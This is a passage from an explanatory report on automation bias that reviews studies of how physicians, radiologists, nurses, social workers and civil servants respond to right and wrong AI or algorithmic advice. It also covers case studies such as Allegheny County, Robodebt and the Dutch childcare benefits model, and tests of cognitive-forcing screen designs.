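Written advice from a chatbot is harder to check than a mark on an image, because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical references. Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw the original suggestions, and the other half saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. The errors were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor, according to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration.

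The main outcome was a score out of 100 for diagnostic reasoning. A second score covered only the physician's first choice of diagnosis.

| | No planted errors | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Raw difference | Reported effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

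The raw difference is one group's average minus the other's. The reported effect is an adjusted difference, a statistical model's estimate of what the gap would have been if the groups had been alike in other respects that affect the score. Random assignment makes groups alike only on average, and with 22 people in each, one group can easily be a little stronger by chance. If the physicians who saw the planted errors would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others when everyone received the same advice, a true loss of 14.0 points would appear as a gap of 11.6. The choice between the two figures matters little here because the raw difference lies well inside the confidence interval.

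Both figures probably understate how much a planted error hurt performance on the case it was in. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the physicians given wrong advice lost about 28 points on each case with an error. Only about 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The loss was presumably even larger among physicians who read the wrong advice, although this is relative to receiving correct advice, not working alone.

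The size of the main effect also depends on the marking scheme. In the version that MedPath reproduces, the best first-choice diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative earned 9, and most other correct items earned one point each. A physician who adopted a wrong leading diagnosis therefore lost a large part of the marks through that one error. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave only two points for the best first choice. That scheme would probably have produced a smaller main effect, because the groups differed more in their first choices than in their overall scores.

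### Physicians who saw the outcomes

A doctor who works with a faulty system for long enough might notice that patients' outcomes do not match its predictions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with physicians recruited online. In the first, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

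The labels were meaningless, and in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second experiment, with another 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive |
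|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: rating (correct answer 50) | 70 | 51 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rating (correct answer 0) | 68 | 47 |

When the drug was effective, the average physician treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive. Going untreated lowered each patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the label led to about five fewer recoveries in that group.

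The physicians' own choices helped make the labels look right. They treated more of the supposedly sensitive patients, so they would on average have seen about 19 recoveries in that group and 14 in the other. To discover the error, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients, which were the same in both groups, rather than the number of recoveries. Few doctors would track those rates in their heads, and in a hospital the outcomes would emerge over months and someone else might see them.

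Automation bias can explain only part of this. In the second experiment, the physicians gave the useless drug a rating of 47 even for patients whom the AI had labelled less sensitive, which suggests they credited it with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Only the gap of about 20 points between the groups can be due to the labels. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among members of the public, in experiments that did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI. People may trust an official-looking classification whatever its source. Consistent with this, the physicians' attitudes towards AI and their ratings of the system's reliability did not predict how they treated patients.

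The researchers did not tell the physicians how the AI worked or whether anyone had validated it. They suspect that physicians would have paid more attention to the outcomes if the instructions had described the system as experimental. In practice, doctors would also have a patient's history and test results to compare with the label.

### Lower trust and wrong advice

Choudhury and colleagues studied mostly nurses, and their results show that a drop in trust may do little to change behaviour. Participants accepted wrong recommendations half the time, even though each one they accepted lost them ten points. The first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell to about 3.5 at the fifth recommendation. In one of the two series of cases, it had been 5.4 at the fourth. Even so, 28 of the 68 participants accepted the fifth recommendation.

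Given these averages, an organisation cannot take a fall in average trust as a sign that staff will reject bad advice. The averages do not prove that people accepted advice they distrusted, because the 28 may have been the ones whose trust stayed high.

It is less clear that the nurses showed automation bias. The researchers did not set out to test whether participants could diagnose the cases independently, and most nurses would not normally make such diagnoses. If nurses couldn't tell that a plausible diagnosis was wrong, they weren't ignoring contrary evidence when they trusted it. In an exploratory analysis, the difference in trust between right and wrong advice was larger among participants with more than ten years' experience and smaller on cases that participants found hard. Both results are consistent with a lack of knowledge being part of the problem. The participants came from a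 paid online panel, and nobody checked their credentials.

### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Other clinicians have relied on AI too little. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a sliding scale from benign to malignant, saw the AI's rating, and could then change their own rating. The researchers made the AI wrong on five images and told the dermatologists it was about 80% accurate. The 5,352 pairs of first and final ratings divide as follows.

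| First answer | AI | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |

When only the AI was right, the dermatologists ended with the right answer 10% of the time (relative AI reliance). When only the dermatologists were right, they kept their answer 86% of the time (relative self-reliance). The AI's help raised their accuracy from 64% to 65%, while always following the AI would have given 79%. They changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice 82 times, but failed to benefit from right advice 1,245 times.

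The dermatologists mostly kept their first answers whether the AI was right or wrong, so their high self-reliance does not mean that they were good at spotting its errors. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14% of the cases where the AI wrongly disagreed with them, and from a wrong answer to a right one in only 10% of the cases where it rightly disagreed. On the sliding scale, they did move slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. The researchers counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of the switches may have been small adjustments.

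These results differ greatly from the nurses', but part of the contrast comes from the measure. When the AI was wrong, the dermatologists' final answers were wrong in 625 of 1,115 cases, or 56%, which is close to the nurses' 50%. But in 543 of those 625 cases, the dermatologist had already been wrong before seeing the advice. The nurses gave no answer before seeing the advice, so their errors can't be separated in the same way. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the dermatologists' specialist knowledge and the different task may explain the contrast.

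Chatbot studies have also found under-reliance. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why the physicians gained so little from it, but suggested that some may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one when the AI erred, and sometimes failed to adopt its correct suggestions. The bad suggestions that misled them tended to appear early and with little help in interpreting them.

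### Cancer detection in Swedish screening

None of these experiments affected a patient. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI helped radiologists detect suspicious findings and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% less reading to do. The groups contained 53,043 and 52,872 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, so the difference is about 75 cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.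 Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The outcome most relevant to automation bias is the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has found nothing. If radiologists had stopped looking carefully where the AI flagged nothing, interval cancers should have become more common. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial ruled out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit, but did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

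Some of the additional detections may not have helped the women. There were about 75 more detections, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining cancers might have surfaced later or never caused symptoms, and the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have done harm). It also compared two whole procedures, so it did not isolate what radiologists did when the AI was wrong. Some radiologists may well have missed tumours because the AI did not flag them, as in the eye-tracking experiment, but the results suggest that any such losses were smaller than the gains.

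### How errors and benefits can coexist

An AI can seriously mislead doctors when it is wrong and still help them on balance if it is wrong rarely enough. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without a real AI model. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Accuracy fell after the AI's advice in 32 readings. Of these, 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, which is one for every ten errors the AI made. Accuracy improved more often than it fell.

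The dermatologists' results allow a rough calculation of how much the error rate matters. Right advice raised their accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 7.1 points. If *e* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, the average change in accuracy is:

Net effect = (1 − *e*) × 3.1 − *e* × 7.1

The next table applies this formula to the error rates in four of the studies, assuming the dermatologists would have reacted to each right or wrong suggestion in the same way.

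| AI error rate | Study with that rate | Change in right answers per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | Lung pathology | +29 |
| 21% | Küper and colleagues | +10 |
| 30% | Dratsch and colleagues | +1 |
| 52% | Choudhury and colleagues | −22 |

Following advice in the same way would help in the first row and do harm in the last, and it stops being useful once the AI is wrong in about 31% of cases. An experiment in which the AI is wrong 30% or 50% of the time therefore tests how people respond to errors, and its overall accuracy is weak evidence of whether a better system would help them.

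Doctors may check less when errors are rare, but the AI could still improve overall accuracy even if each error misled them much more. If each wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points, roughly the gap among inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, an AI with a 2.3% error rate would still add about 17 correct answers per 1,000 images.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a chatbot's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted 92% of the wrong advice that conflicted with their own right answer when it came without a supporting citation, but only 35% when it had one. They also adopted right advice more often when it had a supporting citation, with relative AI reliance rising from 34% to 77%. The physicians themselves judged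 whether a source supported the answer, so those who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to say that its sources supported it.

AI systems can have high error rates in practice. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Independent researchers later tested it on records of 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, as Sánchez reports. Staff who saw alerts for one patient at a time had little chance of noticing how poor the model was overall. A net benefit can also hide harm to particular patients, especially if the AI's errors fall mostly on one group.

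### What vignettes and simulated AI leave unknown

A vignette contains everything the clinician will learn about the patient. In practice, doctors can repeat an examination, order another test or ask a colleague, and any of these might expose an AI's mistake. But interruptions and long patient lists may leave them less time to check than study participants have. The rate of over-reliance in clinics could therefore be higher or lower than in the vignette studies.

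Simulated AI creates a different uncertainty, because researchers choose which cases the AI gets wrong. Küper and colleagues chose the images for wrong advice at random, but a real system probably makes more of its mistakes on ambiguous images, which doctors often find hard too. Doctors would then have fewer right answers to abandon because of wrong advice, but would also be less able to correct the AI's mistakes. The net effect depends on how much the AI's errors overlap with the doctors' own, which a simulation with random errors can't show.

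These trials do not show how people respond to the first serious mistake after months of good advice, which is the most important question for safety, because their errors were frequent. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw ten correct suggestions before the errors began, and the nurses saw four.

Short experiments also can't show whether using AI gradually weakens people's own skills. Sánchez found direct evidence of this in only one study, of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. When working without AI, they found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

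The evidence of benefit comes largely from big trials, and the evidence of harm from small ones. Sánchez attributes some of this imbalance to trial design, because researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm. Sánchez also warns against treating weak evidence of harm as evidence of safety. A screening trial could measure over-reliance directly by having radiologists record their own judgment before seeing the AI's in a random sample of examinations, and later comparing both judgments with the women's outcomes.

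## What happens when government staff use AI advice

When officials use AI advice, their employer decides what else they see, how long they get for each case and what they must do to depart from it. Experiments mostly keep these conditions fixed to study how people respond to the advice. Causes are harder to isolate in live systems, but studying them shows what officials do when the decisions are real.

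### Dutch civil servants and selective adherence

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants who were told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who were told it came from an expert. A second experiment with 904 people and a third with 1,345 civil servants gave the same result.

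This is good evidence that officials don't defer to algorithms more than to other sources, at least on this task, but they may still defer too readily to advice of any kind.

The second experiment also tested for selective adherence (following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it does not) by varying the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

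Selective adherence can produce unequal results even if the algorithm treats everyone alike. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 100 claimants in each of two groups, and caseworkers clear 40 in the first group but only 20 in the second. That leaves 60 people under wrongful investigation in the first group and 80 in the second. An agency that looked only at the overall override rate of 30% would miss this difference.

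The civil servants in the third experiment showed no selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the researchers had not tested civil servants before the scandal. These officials may always have differed from the earlier participants, or they may have guessed what the experiment was about.

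Some evidence of selective adherence comes from outside the laboratory. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research by Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Both patterns helped widen the racial gap in incarceration after the scores came into use.

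### West Point cadets and the identification of aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who were tested in May 2025, with 702 people who did the same experiment in 2022. The 2022 group came from nine countries, including the United States, and were all aged 25 or under and had attended university.

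Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong. The researchers described the source either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing.

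| Source of the advice | Cadets who changed their answer | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

(The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates of 14% and 23%, roughly double these, so the gap between the groups is better established than the level.)

The description of the testing clearly affected the cadets, while whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference to either group. Giving more weight to a well-tested source is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it could not help the cadets tell good advice from bad. An organisation whose staff respond this way needs to be sure that what they hear about a system's testing is true.

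In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against all three clues. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 such rounds (3.9%), and the comparison group did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

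The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' lower rate. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, getting 77% right, while the comparison group got 52%, barely better than guessing. Part of the gap may therefore reflect skill at the task rather than automation bias. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets also took part three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar.

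The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance. The 45% figure is doubtful because the 1,592 rounds almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which the comparison group would have received AI advice of any kind, so they seem to include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, participants who kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

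### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and another predicts whether there will be a further report. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. The worker also has the information from the call and can look up the family in the county's records. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the system labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

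A technical fault then created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. Some database queries returned zeros instead of real information about a family, so the screen showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those where the label was a mistake. They were therefore more likely to override a wrong label than a right one, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a family with a true score of 17 is still at high risk and the call might have been alarming whatever the score.

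Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The flight-simulator students and the British mammography readers missed far more when the machine failed to alert them.

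The investigations suggest that the workers were right to worry. Among investigated families with displayed scores in the same range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The social workers who visited the families may have relied on some of the same records, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

The hotline workers took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45% of all cases both before and after its launch, but the rate among families whose correct score called for the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. The share of investigations that led the county to open a new case rose from 18% to 21%. There was no sign of the selective adherence that Albright found in Kentucky. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, investigations rose for both Black and white children, slightly more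 for white children.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records explains much of this. The fault had corrupted the inputs to the score, but a worker who opened the family's file could still read the correct history. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people trained with it would do as well.

The screen gave no reasons for the score. The researchers think reasons might have changed the result in two ways. Workers might have discovered the fault if they saw that the model had counted no previous reports for a well-known family. Or they might have trusted the summary of reasons and stopped opening the file, which would have led to more omission errors.

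### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Staff in Poland had a similar power to override the computer's result, but they almost never used it. From 2014, job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 questions. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor chose the rest from preset options during an interview. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. About a third of unemployed people were placed in the third profile, which in most places meant no real help, and they had no right of appeal.

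A counsellor could change the profile but had to type a justification. The software recorded the change and warned the counsellor that it would. Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had used the option at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of all profiles.

The clerks had little time to do more. In 2014, there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and interviews that December lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. The following year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

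Automation bias does not explain all of this. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Even counsellors who doubted a profile had reason to accept it, because accepting it took no effort, while changing it took time and left a record with their name on it. They resembled the Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred to use risk-assessment tools they did not find especially reliable. Warning the counsellors about automation bias would not have given them a reason to act differently.

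The 0.58% rate also understates how much the counsellors influenced the results, because they could change the answers used in the calculation. One question, about what made it hard for the person to find work, had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. A counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she chose "too much competition" if a homeless person's only problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score.

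If a counsellor chooses answers to get the profile they want, the log records that the official accepted the computer's result. This is another reason, besides the arithmetic, to distrust a low override rate. It also matters for the people affected, because a convenient choice from a list, unlike a typed justification, leaves an auditor nothing to examine, and job centres had instructions to hide the answer options from the people they interviewed.

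The ministry described profiling as advice to staff, who would have the final say, but it also wanted to reduce their discretion and make decisions more uniform. According to the training materials, counsellors could change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match the answers they gave, so one purpose of the override was to catch people who gave false answers to get more help.

AlgorithmWatch reports that Poland's Supreme Audit Office later found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018, the constitutional court ruled that parliament should have specified in law what data the system could use, and the government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

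### The Dutch childcare benefits model

*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority used to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority ran the model every month before making payments, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In July 2020, according to the same letter, the data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory and unnecessary.

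Officials reviewed some of the applications with high scores by hand. They received no information about why the system had given a high score, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Without that information, an official can look for mistakes in the application but cannot judge whether the score had a sound basis. But a high score did not always lead to a review. Another letter to the Tweede Kamer notes that staff did not review applications in which nothing had changed.

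A Dutch study published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house, compared manual reviews of applications selected by the model with reviews that began in other ways. It found no indication that officials reviewed the applications selected by the model more harshly. Officials marked these applications for special treatment more often, but this seldom led to further action. The extra marks could mean that the scores had made officials more suspicious, or that the model had picked out applications with more problems.

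Even officials who reviewed every application impartially could not have corrected a discriminatory selection of cases. Suppose that a model sends 4% of foreign nationals' applications and 2% of Dutch nationals' applications for review, and that officials wrongly stop payments in one in ten reviews in both groups. Foreign nationals would then wrongly lose payments at twice the rate of Dutch nationals (0.4% against 0.2%). The study's conclusion is therefore compatible with Amnesty International's charge that the system had no meaningful human oversight. To find this kind of harm, someone has to examine how the model chooses cases, which an official who opens one file at a time cannot do.

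### Robodebt, with the official largely removed

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when hardly anyone reviews the cases. It used a simple calculation, not AI. A computer took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits.

Averaging income in this way could create a false debt for someone with irregular work. For example, a woman might earn 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, lose her job, and correctly report no income while she receives benefits in the second half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits. Under the scheme, recipients were largely responsible for proving such a figure wrong. According to Amnesty International's *Amnesty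 report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights*, the scheme indiscriminately issued erroneous debts to people who were already vulnerable.

In most cases no official reviewed the calculation, so automation bias does not explain these errors. An official with the woman's payslips could have seen the mistake in minutes. But restoring human sign-off would not have been enough, because an official who saw only the averaged figure would have had no grounds to object to it.

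### Medicare's prior-authorisation pilot

The United States is testing AI decisions on what care to cover in Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. The pilot, called WISeR, covers 15 treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. Knowles (2026) describes the procedure in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*. A doctor uploads the reasons for a treatment, and an AI system run by a private company assesses whether Medicare should cover it. If the AI denies the request, a human clinician at the company must review the denial. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, says doctors should have an answer within 72 hours.

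Doctors report a different experience. Jeb Shepard of the Washington State Medical Association told Knowles that some patients had waited four weeks or longer. Some companies readily explain their denials, but others have been hard to reach or have struggled to give a reason. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful back condition, was denied a steroid injection three times, although his doctors supplied more documentation. The third time, he learned that AI had made the decision.

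If the company followed the rule, a clinician had reviewed each of those denials. Magnuson's account shows that a patient can go through three rounds without seeing any sign of the human review, though it does not show that the reviews didn't happen or that the denials were wrong. The clinician also works for the company whose system produced the denial, and may be less free to disagree with it than a reviewer employed elsewhere.

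Requiring review only for denials makes sense as protection for patients, because a wrong denial can leave someone in pain. But it does nothing about treatments the AI wrongly approves, which also matter in a scheme meant to reduce waste. For denials, the most useful evidence would be how often clinicians reverse the AI and whether independent doctors agree with the denials those clinicians uphold.

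### Conditions that separate the cases

Staff could disagree with the computer in most of these systems, so the formal power to override does not explain the differences between them.

| System | Evidence besides the output | Reasons for the output | Departing from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | The call and the county's records | None shown | Supervisor's approval, only to drop a case with the mandatory label |
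| Poland | A short interview | Ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a court ruling in 2016 | Typed justification for any change |
| Dutch benefits | The application | None shown | Official completed a manual review |
| Robodebt | Recipient had to supply it | A simple calculation | Little human review |
| WISeR | The doctor's documents | Some companies struggle to give them | Clinician must review every denial |

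Access to independent information probably mattered most. The Allegheny workers could find the truth in the family's records even when the score was badly wrong, but nobody could have found it from Robodebt's averages alone. Information is also of little use without time to consider it. A Polish counsellor could question the unemployed person directly, but usually had only a few minutes for the whole interview.

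The effect of giving staff reasons for the AI's advice is less clear. The lack of reasons made the Dutch officials' task harder, but the Allegheny workers corrected many errors without them. Reasons may matter most to officials who have no other way to assess a case.

When staff have to justify overriding an AI system, it is easier to accept its output. Workers in Allegheny County could investigate a family with a low score without asking anyone, but needed approval to drop a case with the mandatory label. They dealt well with scores that were too low, but still investigated most of the families who were given the label by mistake. The approval rule may partly explain this, but so may caution, because failing to investigate a child in danger is usually worse than investigating a family unnecessarily.

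Allegheny workers dropped about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, while Polish counsellors changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. The need for permission or a justification cannot alone explain so large a gap. The Allegheny County agency had limited resources for investigating families, so dropping a weak case left more time for others. Polish counsellors gained nothing by changing a profile and had the next person waiting.

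## Changing what staff see and when they see it

Redesigning a screen is usually cheaper than hiring more caseworkers. The software can withhold the AI's answer until the official has recorded her own, explain the AI's answer, or show how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers have tested all three changes, and the most useful trials report how people respond to both right and wrong advice.

### Cognitive forcing

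Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes users think for themselves when they make a decision. Doctors used such steps before they had AI, for example by working through a checklist, pausing before settling on a diagnosis, or ruling out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely examine each AI suggestion and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is, which an explanation can improve even if nobody reads it closely.

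The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Each participant worked under two of several conditions. In some, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, and in another there was no AI. In the three forcing conditions, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

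| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row follows from the first two because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people who had no AI still did much better on those questions. Forcing also seems to have lowered the share of right answers by about five points when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would have produced about four fewer right answers per 100 questions. That figure is rough because it depends on a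 small difference that could be due to chance.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an own-answer-first rule to a simple delay. The benefit was also unclear on the full task, which included choosing the replacement. Participants followed wrong suggestions on the full task 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

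Participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so staff may dislike the designs that protect them best. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which Louise David and colleagues found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across many kinds of task. Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants who enjoy demanding thought with those who do not. When the AI was wrong, forcing designs raised correct answers on the whole task from 2% to 11% in the first group, but only from 3% to 6% in the second. Both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient.

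Another kind of forcing gives users only part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and the other in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions in these tasks.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

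The meal task was easy to check in one respect, because the photograph showed the ingredient the AI had overlooked. A randomised trial published in npj Digital Medicine on 13 November 2026 used heart sounds, which are harder to judge. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes the design and results. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help, while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also mismatched the audio and visual cues. One group formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, and the other saw the AI's answer first.

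The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Even at the start they were less accurate than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its right answers. By the end, every answer from the AI was wrong, and the physicians correctly overrode about 58% of them.

Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Some physicians had probably overridden many of its answers without concluding that the system was failing. An agency that relies on staff to report a deteriorating AI may therefore find out late. The researchers suggest that organisations monitor patterns across thousands of decisions, which no individual reviewer can see.

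Cognitive forcing did not improve performance. In the last block, physicians who formed their own view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. If the groups were the same size, each had only 24 people, so the result is weak evidence that forcing did harm, but it makes a large benefit on this task unlikely.

One possible reason is that a first answer protects people only if it is right and they are confident enough to keep it. A physician who is unsure about a heart sound may write down a guess and abandon it as soon as the AI disagrees. If so, the results differ from those of the meal experiment because the tasks differ in how hard answers are to check. Early researchers had also suspected that difficulty in checking was a cause of automation bias.

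Neely notes that the trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, that 38% of participants were still in training, and that the AI failed more abruptly than most systems do in practice. A more gradual failure would presumably be even harder to notice.

### Who goes first

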